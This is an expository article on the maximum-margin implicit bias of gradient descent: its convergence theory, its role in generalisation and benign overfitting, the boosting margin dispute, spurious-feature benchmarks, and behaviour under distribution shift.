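# When the maximum-margin bias of gradient descent helps generalisation and when it hurts

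## Margins, gradient descent and features that stop working

The maximum-margin bias of gradient descent is its tendency, when a classifier can fit the training data without error, to move the classifier towards the decision boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which reduces a measure of error on the training data. Many settings of the weights reduce that error equally well, and the training objective does not single out the one with the widest margin. An algorithm's preference among equally good solutions is called its implicit bias. Researchers have credited the maximum-margin bias with the good accuracy of models that have far more parameters than training examples. They have also blamed it for models that rely on cues, such as the background of a photograph, that stop working once the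 data change.

### Many solutions with zero error

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. In the simplest case, each example has an input xᵢ, which is a list of numbers, and a label yᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w computes w·xᵢ and predicts its sign. The example's margin is yᵢ w·xᵢ, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The usual loss for an example with margin m is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it.

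Training data are separable if some model in the class classifies all of them correctly. They usually are for an overparameterised model, which has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that if the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions of w classify the training set perfectly. These directions differ in how well they do on new data. Doubling any separating w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss tends to zero as the weights grow without limit along any separating direction, so no finite w minimises it, and ERM as stated does not determine the direction.

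One way to rank the separating directions is by their smallest margin. Doubling w doubles the margins without moving the boundary, so the comparison only makes sense after division by the length (norm) of w. The quantity minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, and the max-margin classifier is the one that makes it largest. An equivalent statement is the max-margin problem:

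minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Maximising the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example gives the same direction as minimising the norm of the weights while keeping every margin at least 1. If the nearest example lies at distance γ, the weights need norm 1/γ to bring every margin up to at least 1, so the largest distance gives the smallest norm. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) solves this minimisation problem explicitly, and the examples with a margin of exactly 1 are its support vectors.

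*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-dimensional dataset built around four points. Two of them, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), have label +1, and their mirror images, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), have label −1. Any w whose direction lies within an arc about 127 degrees wide separates these four. The horizontal direction does, but the nearest points lie only 0.5 from its boundary, and giving them a margin of 1 takes w = (2, 0), with squared norm 4. The diagonal direction puts the nearest points √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary, which is the largest distance any direction achieves. Along it, w = (0.5, 0.5) gives all four points a margin of exactly 1 with a squared norm of only 0.5.

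### Why gradient descent gets there, and why slowly

Soudry and colleagues proved that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up solving the max-margin problem. Their theorem requires linearly separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail (the logistic loss qualifies) and a small enough step size. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

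where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset; in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. So the norm of w diverges to infinity while its direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier.

The weights w cannot converge to a finite value, because moving along a separating direction from any w raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero, and gradient descent drives the norm of w and all the margins to infinity.

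With the exponential loss e^(−m), which the logistic loss resembles once margins are large, each step adds to w a weighted sum of the training examples (each multiplied by its label), and the weight of an example is e^(−m). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When w has norm 1, the nearer one has 2.7 times the weight of the farther one. When w has norm 10, the ratio is about 22,000. As the norm grows, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. The initial value of w becomes negligible relative to the accumulated updates, and the direction of w approaches a combination of only the nearest examples, with non-negative coefficients.

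That is also a description of ŵ. The solution of the max-margin problem is a non-negative combination of its support vectors, with every other example at a margin above 1. These requirements are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the counterpart for constrained problems of asking that a gradient be zero. The linear max-margin problem is convex, so any point that meets them is the optimum. (The sketch takes for granted that the direction of w converges to something. Much of the full proof goes into showing that it does.)

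The same exponentials make convergence slow. Once the support vectors have margins of about log t, their weights in the gradient are about 1/t, so step t adds only about 1/t to w, and these steps sum to about log t. The remainder ρ does not shrink, but the norm of w grows like log t, so the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction falls as 1/log t. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t. Halving the error in direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a million million.

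Wang, Min and Wu (2024), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, proved that under mild conditions on the data, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction no faster than 1/log t, so the upper bound at that rate is tight. Their toy dataset has three points. After each is multiplied by its label, two lie at (γ, s) and one at (γ, −s). The max-margin direction is horizontal because it depends only on the points' positions, but the gradient also depends on how many points are at each position. Two examples pull w upwards and one pulls it down, and the pulls balance only when w has a vertical component of log 2/(2s), where the lone example has twice the weight of each of the other two. This vertical component stays fixed while the horizontal component grows like log t, so the tilt shrinks at the rate 1/log t. In the limit only the positions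 of the nearest examples matter, but at any finite time their numbers matter too, so slow convergence can itself leave a classifier relying on the wrong feature.

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. According to the theory, the loss on each misclassified image grows with the norm, so the validation loss can rise even as the number of misclassified images falls. Soudry and colleagues infer that it can be worth training further after the training error has reached zero. Their figures support this only weakly, since validation error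 was already 9.1% at epoch 400, when training error was 0.07%, and fell only from 8.92% to 8.9% between epochs 2,000 and 4,000.

Whether gradient descent reaches the max-margin solution depends on several details of the set-up. Losses whose tails fall off only polynomially do not lead to it. A fixed penalty on the norm of the weights does not in general lead to it either; the penalty has to shrink to zero. If the model has an intercept b, entered as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the ordinary SVM minimises ‖w‖². The margin also depends on the choice of norm, and other optimisers can maximise margins defined by other norms, so *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin for a general norm.

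### Networks and sequence models

The theory is weaker for neural networks and centres on homogeneity. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms or skip connections, and L is then the number of layers. The natural normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by the L-th power of the weight norm.

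In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) showed that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. They also showed that any direction the weights settle on is the direction of a KKT point of the corresponding problem, which is to minimise the squared norm of all the weights while keeping every training example's margin at least 1. Progress is slow, as in the linear case. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained at a constant learning rate had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

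The proof did not show that the weights settle on a direction, and for some artificial smooth functions they circle for ever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks of any width built from the usual kinds of layer. They also plotted the margins of a DenseNet, a standard architecture whose skip connections and biases put it outside the theorem, and those margins converged too.

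Because the constraints for a deep network are not convex, a KKT point need not maximise the margin, just as a flat spot in a landscape need not be a summit. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In fully connected ReLU networks with two layers, it may end at a point that is not even a local optimum, and for a suitable dataset this happens with positive probability from a random start. In one of their examples, the weights of one hidden neuron grow without bound while those of a second stay fixed, so the second neuron's share of the total vanishes and the limiting network does not use it. The claim that gradient descent maximises the margin is therefore a theorem for linear models but only a loose description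 of most networks people use.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed that convergence to KKT points also holds for networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including those with skip connections. The result requires a stronger separability condition, under which the loss must at some point in training become small relative to how far the network departs from homogeneity.

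*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) extends the theory to sequence models. A linear state space model reads a sequence token by token and updates a hidden state with the same matrix each time, so the influence of the first token in a sequence of length l passes through a product of l + 1 weight matrices. As the weights grow, long sequences can gain margin faster than short ones. Because the gradient weights each example by e^(−m), where m is its margin, these long sequences stop affecting training sooner. The limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a problem in which only the examples whose margins grow slowest, often those from the shortest sequences, must have a margin of at least 1, while the rest just have to avoid being misclassified.

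The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction, and that each margin grows like a whole-number power of the weight norm. That power, called the effective degree, can be lower than the degree of the margin formula, because leading terms may cancel along the training path. In a single-example dataset constructed to show this, the formula has degree 4 but the margin grows only linearly, and the condition of Cai and colleagues fails. In the paper's experiments with linear models, on synthetic data and MNIST, all three assumptions held in many cases, but the sequence models in use are nonlinear.

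None of these theorems covers training data that the model cannot separate. If the two classes overlap in every direction, the logistic loss has a finite minimum, gradient descent converges to it, and there is no positive margin to maximise. In intermediate cases, the data are not separable but the weights still grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues credit Ji and Telgarsky with a 2018 analysis of these cases.

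The theory also doesn't cover training that stops early, and convergence to the max-margin direction is logarithmic, so slow that all real training stops early. Vardi reports that Shamir showed a linear classifier reaches a good margin on most of the training examples long before it gets close to the max-margin direction, so it can have the benefits of the limit without reaching it. But Vardi also reports that, for a simple class of deep linear networks, stopping at a fixed loss, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰, can leave the network with a different bias from the one it would have in the limit, depending on the size of the initial weights. A claim that a trained network made a mistake because it maximised the margin therefore needs evidence that it had come close to doing so.

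### Core and spurious features

The margin is measured on training examples. Whether a large margin helps the classifier generalise depends on which features it used to obtain that margin, and on whether those features still predict the label in new data.

The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. Most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds wherever the photograph was taken. The background is a spurious feature, correlated with the label in training but not reliably afterwards. A model that has learnt "green means cow" will do well on new photographs from the same source but fail on a cow at the beach. The majority groups are cows on grass and camels on sand, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority groups are cows on sand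 and camels on grass. If the minority groups become more common at test time, the model's accuracy falls. This is a failure of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning accuracy on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

How much the training algorithm contributes to a classifier's reliance on the background depends on the task. Suppose the animal's shape is clear in every photograph, so the core feature determines the label. A classifier can then ignore the background without losing accuracy, even on the training distribution. If gradient descent still produces one that relies on the background, the cause must be how training selects among classifiers that fit equally well, and the max-margin bias is a plausible explanation.

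Suppose that many of the photographs are blurred, so that the shape the model can make out indicates the right animal 90% of the time, while the background does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the background is right in 68% of cases, so the best possible classifier for the training distribution always follows the background and is 95% accurate. If the correlation vanishes at test time, so that the background is right only half the time, that classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, while one that used shape alone would still be 90% accurate. This failure can be explained without any bias of gradient descent, because the spurious feature was informative in training and any method that optimises for accuracy on the training distribution will learn to use it. The remedy would have to come from outside ERM, for example from extra information about the groups.

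Real datasets are not labelled by the kind of task they pose. A person can usually recognise a bird without its background, but for a network with imperfect features, the task may be like the one with the blurred photographs.

### Four benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

Much of the experimental work uses the same few datasets.

- **Waterbirds** consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matches the bird. Only 184 training images, or 3.8%, show landbirds on water, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), against 2,225 images in the test set.
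- **CelebA** is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Of the men in the training set 98% are not blond, which leaves blond men as a small minority group.
- **CivilComments** contains comments from online discussions, which human raters marked as toxic or not. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender, because comments that mention certain identities carry the toxic label more often.
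- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is more common among the contradictions.

Sagawa and colleagues brought all of these except CivilComments into wide use for this purpose with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Their published code lets others choose different spurious attributes for CelebA and MultiNLI, or different backgrounds and group sizes for Waterbirds.

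Average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. A model that misclassified only the landbirds on water would still score 96% on data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set. The standard measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among test groups defined by label and spurious feature. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) finds no significant shift between the training and test data of CelebA and MultiNLI, so on those two datasets worst-group accuracy serves as a proxy for performance under a shift that the test set does not contain. This works because overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy if only the proportions of the groups change.

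The guarantee no longer holds when the makeup of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the existing methods it compared.

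## Large margins and accuracy on data of the same kind

The original argument for the max-margin bias is that it helps on new examples from the same source as the training data. As Vardi explains it, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, and classical bounds limit the error of a linear classifier with a large margin. Bounds based on the number of parameters give no guarantee once a model has more parameters than examples. Margin bounds use a ratio of two lengths instead of the number of parameters.

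### A bound that does not count parameters

One way to derive such a bound is to leave out each training example in turn. The max-margin solution is ŵ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and only support vectors can have αᵢ > 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with ŵ gives ‖ŵ‖² = Σ αᵢ, because yᵢ⟨ŵ, xᵢ⟩ = 1 for each support vector. Since ‖ŵ‖ = 1/γ, where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, the αᵢ add up to 1/γ².

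If a classifier trained on the other n − 1 examples misclassifies example i, adding example i back and retraining must raise its margin from 0 or less to at least 1. If no input is longer than R, the weights must move by at least 1/R, and the smallest possible ‖w‖² rises by at least 1/R². But adding back an example with coefficient αᵢ raises this minimum by at most αᵢ²R², so αᵢ must be at least 1/R². Since the αᵢ add up to 1/γ², at most R²/γ² examples can be misclassified when left out.

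Example i played no part in the retraining, so it serves as a new test example from the same distribution. Averaging over random training sets, all of them separable, gives

expected error ≤ average of R² / (γ² n)

for a max-margin classifier trained on n − 1 examples. The number of parameters appears nowhere. The step that treats the left-out example as a test example is the only one that involves test data, and it fails if the test data come from a different distribution.

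With 10,000 examples, inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, R²/γ² is 100 and the bound on the error is 1%, however many parameters the model has. With 200 examples and the same margin, the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.01, it is 100%. The formula also shows how small a margin must be before the bound becomes uninformative. If the labels are coin flips, the true error is 50%, so R²/γ² must average at least n/2, which for 10,000 examples corresponds to a margin of about 0.014. Versions of the bound that hold with high probability for a single training set have extra constants and logarithmic factors, so they need larger margins or more data.

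The argument is weaker for neural networks. Similar bounds exist, but Vardi notes that it is unclear how tight they are and whether they apply at realistic training-set sizes.

### The boosting dispute

A prominent test of the margin explanation came from boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. The standard algorithm, AdaBoost, adds one base classifier per round and gives more weight in each round to the examples on which the current vote is wrong or narrow. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. (This normalises by the sum of the voting weights instead of their Euclidean length.)

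Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the trees' combined vote made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, with more than two million tree nodes in the vote, the test error was 3.1%. The training error stayed at zero, so it could not explain this further improvement, but the share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100.

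For any threshold θ, their theorem bounds the test error by the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ plus a term of order √(d/(mθ²)), up to logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the base classifiers. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. The proof approximates the full vote with a small committee of base classifiers drawn at random from it. If most margins are large, the committee agrees with the full vote on most examples, and there are few enough possible committees that their training error reliably approximates their test error.

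The bound is loose. Even if every margin exceeds 0.5 and there are only a million possible base classifiers, it is still roughly 30% for 10,000 examples. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that it becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples and offered it as a qualitative explanation.

Leo Breiman tested that explanation with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that drives the minimum margin towards its largest possible value. As Reyzin and Schapire (2006) recount in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Breiman reported in 1999 that arc-gv produced higher margins throughout the training set but did worse on test data in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

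Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves, averaging over ten random splits of each dataset. They reproduced Breiman's result but found that the two algorithms had built different trees.

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv (%) | Minimum margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
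| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Deeper trees can take many more shapes, so d is larger, and a higher margin does not guarantee a smaller bound. This removes the contradiction but does not fully explain arc-gv's higher error. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's error was almost twice AdaBoost's, although its trees were only 0.06 levels deeper. The gap between test and training error for individual trees was only slightly larger with arc-gv, by 0.1 percentage points on those digits and by 1 point at most.

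To keep complexity equal, Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, trees with a single split. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the higher minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but its average margins were between 0.05 and 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost also had lower test error on four of the five, by at most 0.7 points. Because arc-gv could not build more complex trees, it raised the smallest margins by lowering most of the others.

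The minimum margin depends on a single example, which may be an outlier or have the wrong label. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 examples have margins above 0.5 and the last has a margin of 0.001. A bound based on the minimum margin is then useless, but the last example adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error bound of Schapire and colleagues with θ = 0.5. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a bound based on the equilibrium margin, another summary of the margin distribution. It is sharper than Breiman's bound, which uses the minimum margin, and they concluded that the minimum margin may not be crucial. Gradient descent on the logistic loss still maximises the minimum margin in the limit, which makes data with wrong labels a hard case for its bias.

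### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, the max-margin classifier has to fit those too, with a margin of at least 1 on each. When the data has enough dimensions, this reduces accuracy on new data surprisingly little, and researchers call the effect benign overfitting.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, studied two clusters centred at μ and −μ in p dimensions, one for each label, with noise of roughly equal size in every direction. A fraction η of the labels are then wrong, and an adversary may choose which. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the max-margin classifier's error on equally noisy test labels is at most

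η + exp(−c ‖μ‖⁴ / p).

When the labels flip at random, no classifier can have an error below η. The theorem requires η to be below a small constant and n to be at least a constant multiple of log(1/δ). The squared signal ‖μ‖² must be at least a constant multiple of log(n/δ), and the dimension p must be at least a constant multiple of both n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ). The theorem does not specify these constants, so we cannot use it to tell whether a particular dataset meets the conditions.

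It works because random vectors in many dimensions are almost orthogonal. A classifier can fit a wrong label by using the noise in that one example, and this hardly affects its output on anything else. Treat the noise vectors as exactly orthogonal to one another and to μ, with squared length p. Every training example is then a support vector with a margin of exactly 1, so the max-margin classifier coincides with minimum-norm interpolation, which fits every label exactly with the smallest weights. Let s = ŵ·μ be the contribution of the signal to the output. A correctly labelled example gets s from the signal and needs 1 − s from its own noise, while a mislabelled one gets −s and needs 1 + s. Solving for s gives

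s = (1 − 2η) k / (1 + k), with k = n‖μ‖² / p.

On a new example, the output multiplied by the true label has mean s and standard deviation ‖ŵ‖ = √((n/p)(1 − (1 − 2η)s)).

With n = 100, p = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 200 and 10% of labels flipped, s is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Misclassifying a new example requires a deviation of about 4.5 standard deviations, which happens a few times in a million. The classifier has still memorised all ten wrong labels. Each mislabelled example has a coefficient only 1.3 times that of a correctly labelled one, because its own noise must contribute 1.13 to its margin instead of 0.87. Similarly, Chatterji and Long's proof relies on the loss on any one example staying within a constant factor of the loss on any other at every step of gradient descent, so the mislabelled examples never dominate the gradient.

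The margin bound cannot explain this accuracy. In the example, R²/(γ²n) is about 0.9, while the error on equally noisy labels is 10%. Almost all of the margin comes from memorised noise, which would give nearly as wide a margin with random labels.

### Conditions on signal and dimension

When the signal is too weak, the memorised noise drowns it out. Lowering ‖μ‖² from 200 to 20 in the example leaves the mean only half a standard deviation above zero, and about 31% of new examples end up on the wrong side. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, located this threshold for data without flipped labels, where the only noise is the overlap of the clusters. For equal variance in all directions their bound on the error is

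exp(−C n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖² + p)),

which contains the same ratio as the calculation above with η = 0. It requires ‖μ‖ to exceed a constant and p to exceed multiples of n² and of n√(log n)‖μ‖. They also proved lower bounds that match, up to constants, when either term of the denominator dominates. In high dimensions ‖μ‖⁴ therefore has to be large compared with p/n for the error to vanish.

Chatterji and Long simulated the effect of adding irrelevant features. They kept 100 training examples and 50 weakly informative features, and raised the total number of features, p, from 100 to 3,000. Training error was always zero, but at the higher levels of informativeness they tried, test error first fell and then slowly rose. The irrelevant features at first help the classifier memorise wrong labels, but as more are added they obscure the informative features.

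With too few dimensions, the classifier fails in a different way, even if the signal is strong. As ‖μ‖ grows with n and p fixed, s approaches 1 − 2η, but the weights needed to fit the wrong labels stop shrinking. With 10% flipped labels, the mean output never rises above about 1.3√(p/n) standard deviations. The orthogonal approximation is rough when p is only a few times n, but *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) proves a similar result for that case. It shows that if p is a fixed multiple of n and some labels are wrong, the max-margin classifier's error on correctly labelled data stays above a positive constant at every sample size. The same classifier generalises if all the labels are correct, and stopping gradient descent early avoids the failure when some are wrong.

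*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) requires the signal to be strong enough for the classifier to generalise but weak enough for it to fit the wrong labels. The upper limit matters less than the early proofs suggested. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) showed that overfitting can be benign even with strong signals and wrong labels, provided the dimension is large enough relative to the sample size. They also dropped the assumption that all the noise vectors have about the same length, requiring only that the vectors be nearly orthogonal.

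If the noise has more variance in some directions than in others, the number of dimensions is a poor guide. Hashimoto and colleagues replace it with the sum of the variances divided by the square root of the sum of the squared variances, which is large only when many directions have comparable variance. According to *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025), an intercept raises the requirement because it adds a constant coordinate that all examples share, which makes them less orthogonal. The increase is greatest when some labels are wrong, but the requirement stays the same when the variance is equal in all directions.

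Shamir's *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) connects these results to the boosting dispute. He splits the inputs into a few meaningful coordinates and a long tail of others that the classifier can use to memorise examples. As the tail grows, the max-margin classifier's weights on the meaningful coordinates come to minimise an average loss over the whole distribution. Each example's loss is the squared shortfall of its margin from 1 on those coordinates, divided by the squared length of its tail. The tail makes up the shortfalls, so maximising the minimum margin over all coordinates comes to minimising this average loss, and no single mislabelled example determines the boundary.

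### When the geometry of the noise changes the result

The orthogonality that protects gradient descent can harm another optimiser, spectral gradient descent. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices. Each input is the sum of a shared signal matrix, multiplied by the true label, and a noise matrix unique to that example. The paper calls the noise a shortcut, but it only provides a way to memorise examples and, unlike a spurious feature, does not correlate with the label. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser for large networks. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices weighted by its singular values, and spectral gradient descent sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step.

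Each noise matrix has rank one and is built from two directions. In the collapsed arrangement, all examples share one of the two directions, and in the dispersed arrangement, each example has its own pair. Braun and colleagues ran gradient descent and spectral gradient descent on 100 examples with a label-noise rate of 45% and noise directions in 100,000 dimensions, changing only the arrangement. With collapsed noise, spectral gradient descent was almost perfectly accurate on new data, while gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed noise, gradient descent was substantially better than spectral gradient descent. All four classifiers fitted the training labels after the first step.

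The explanation for gradient descent is the one given above. Relative to their size, two dispersed noise matrices overlap by about 0.00001, while two collapsed ones overlap by about 0.003 because they share a direction. With 45 wrong labels out of 100, the earlier calculation gives a signal about six times as large as the spread caused by memorised noise in the dispersed case, and about a fiftieth as large in the collapsed case.

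The effect of noise on spectral gradient descent depends on how many separate pieces the noise forms. Collapsed noise matrices add up to a single piece, which gets the same strength as each piece of the signal. Dispersed ones form about 100 pieces, each with strength 1. At the first step the signal also has strength 1, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the gradient. As training continues, the weight on the mislabelled examples grows until it balances the weight on the correct ones, and the signal then almost cancels out of the gradient. By the paper's leading-order formula, the signal's final strength in this experiment would be about 0.003. If the noise matrices are exactly orthogonal, the signal vanishes from the limiting direction. Small random correlations between them preserve enough of the signal for the error to fall exponentially with the number of examples.

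Which of the two optimisers generalises better also depends on the strength of the noise. If dispersed noise is strong enough, gradient descent does no better than chance, while the error of spectral gradient descent still falls as n grows. Spectral gradient descent maximises a margin defined by the largest singular value of the weight matrix, but the margin alone does not determine the outcome, because several classifiers can have the same maximal margin. Braun and colleagues therefore had to follow the weights on the training examples to find which classifier it reaches. They also proved that, in both arrangements, a single step can fit every training label and generalise better than the direction that further training leads to.

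## Fitting data exactly when the inputs shift

A preference for small weights could also help on data from a different source. In the mildest case, covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Most of the exact theory here concerns regression, where the labels are real numbers and the small-norm solution is minimum-norm interpolation. It applies directly to the max-margin classifier only if the two solutions are the same.

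### When every example is a support vector

The max-margin and interpolating solutions coincided in the earlier example with orthogonal noise, but they differ whenever the max-margin solution gives some example a margin above 1. For instance, suppose two examples lie at (1, 0) and (2, 1) after multiplication by their labels. The max-margin solution is w = (1, 0), with margins 1 and 2 and squared norm 1. Interpolation requires both margins to equal 1, which gives w = (1, −1), with squared norm 2. This w is three times the first example minus the second, and the negative coefficient on the second example shows that the two solutions differ.

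If the examples are linearly independent, the interpolating solution is a unique combination of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) proved in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that every example is a support vector, and the interpolating and maximum-margin solutions coincide, exactly when all the coefficients in this combination are positive. An equivalent test leaves out each example in turn, fits the interpolator to the other n − 1, and computes the margin it gives to the one left out. The solutions coincide exactly when that margin is below 1 for every example.

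The leave-one-out test explains why high dimension helps. Suppose the inputs have d independent directions of variance 1 and the labels are unrelated to them. The interpolator then has a length of about √(n/d), so its output on a left-out example is roughly normal with that standard deviation. The largest of n such outputs is about √(2 log n) · √(n/d), which is below 1 when d exceeds 2n log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this is the threshold for Gaussian inputs and found the same threshold in simulations with six distributions. For 1,000 examples, it is about 13,800 dimensions. The original proof, in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* by Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), required d > 10n log n + n − 1, or about 70,000 dimensions for the same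 number of examples.

The equivalence fails when d grows only in proportion to n, though perhaps only narrowly. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula from statistical physics that implies about 99.8% of examples are support vectors when there are ten dimensions per example. With 1,000 examples, that leaves about two exceptions. The equivalence may also depend on the norm. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that it requires far more dimensions when the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

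Unequal variances are a more serious obstacle. Hsu and colleagues handle them by replacing d with two effective dimensions. Their sufficient condition requires the total variance divided by the largest variance to be well above n log n, and the squared total divided by the sum of squared variances to be well above n. In an illustration first published by Muthukumar and colleagues, a linear model fits 32 examples with more than 16,000 sine and cosine features. When the total variance was 21.6 times the largest, all 32 examples were support vectors, so the condition is stricter than necessary. When it was only 2.2 times the largest, 18 were. A single high-variance direction can therefore break the equivalence, however many low-variance directions there are.

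### The error, direction by direction

Suppose the true label is Σ θⱼxⱼ plus noise, and the estimated coefficients are θ̂ⱼ. If the test inputs are uncorrelated across directions, with variance λ̃ⱼ in direction j, the excess squared error is

Σ λ̃ⱼ (θ̂ⱼ − θⱼ)².

Training determines the coefficient errors, and the shift changes only how much each one contributes to the test error. A large error in a direction that hardly varies in the training data can go unnoticed until the test data vary in that direction.

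Suppose there are 100 training examples, one signal direction with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and p weak directions, each with variance 1/p and a true coefficient of 0. The label noise also has variance 1. Let rᵢ be the part of label i left over after fitting the signal direction. When p is large, fitting rᵢ with the weak directions adds about rᵢ² to the squared norm. The signal coefficient in the minimum-norm interpolating solution therefore minimises its own square plus the sum of the squared leftovers. It is about 100/101 on average, with a squared error of about 0.01. The leftovers are mostly noise, and their squares sum to about 100, as do the squared weak coefficients. Since each weak direction has variance 1/p, together they add about 100/p to the error on unshifted data.

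| Test variances | Error with p = 2,000 | Error with p = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060 | 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011 |
| Signal doubled, weak cut to a tenth | 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 | 0.020 + 0.000 = 0.020 |
| Signal halved, weak doubled | 0.005 + 0.100 = 0.105 | 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007 |

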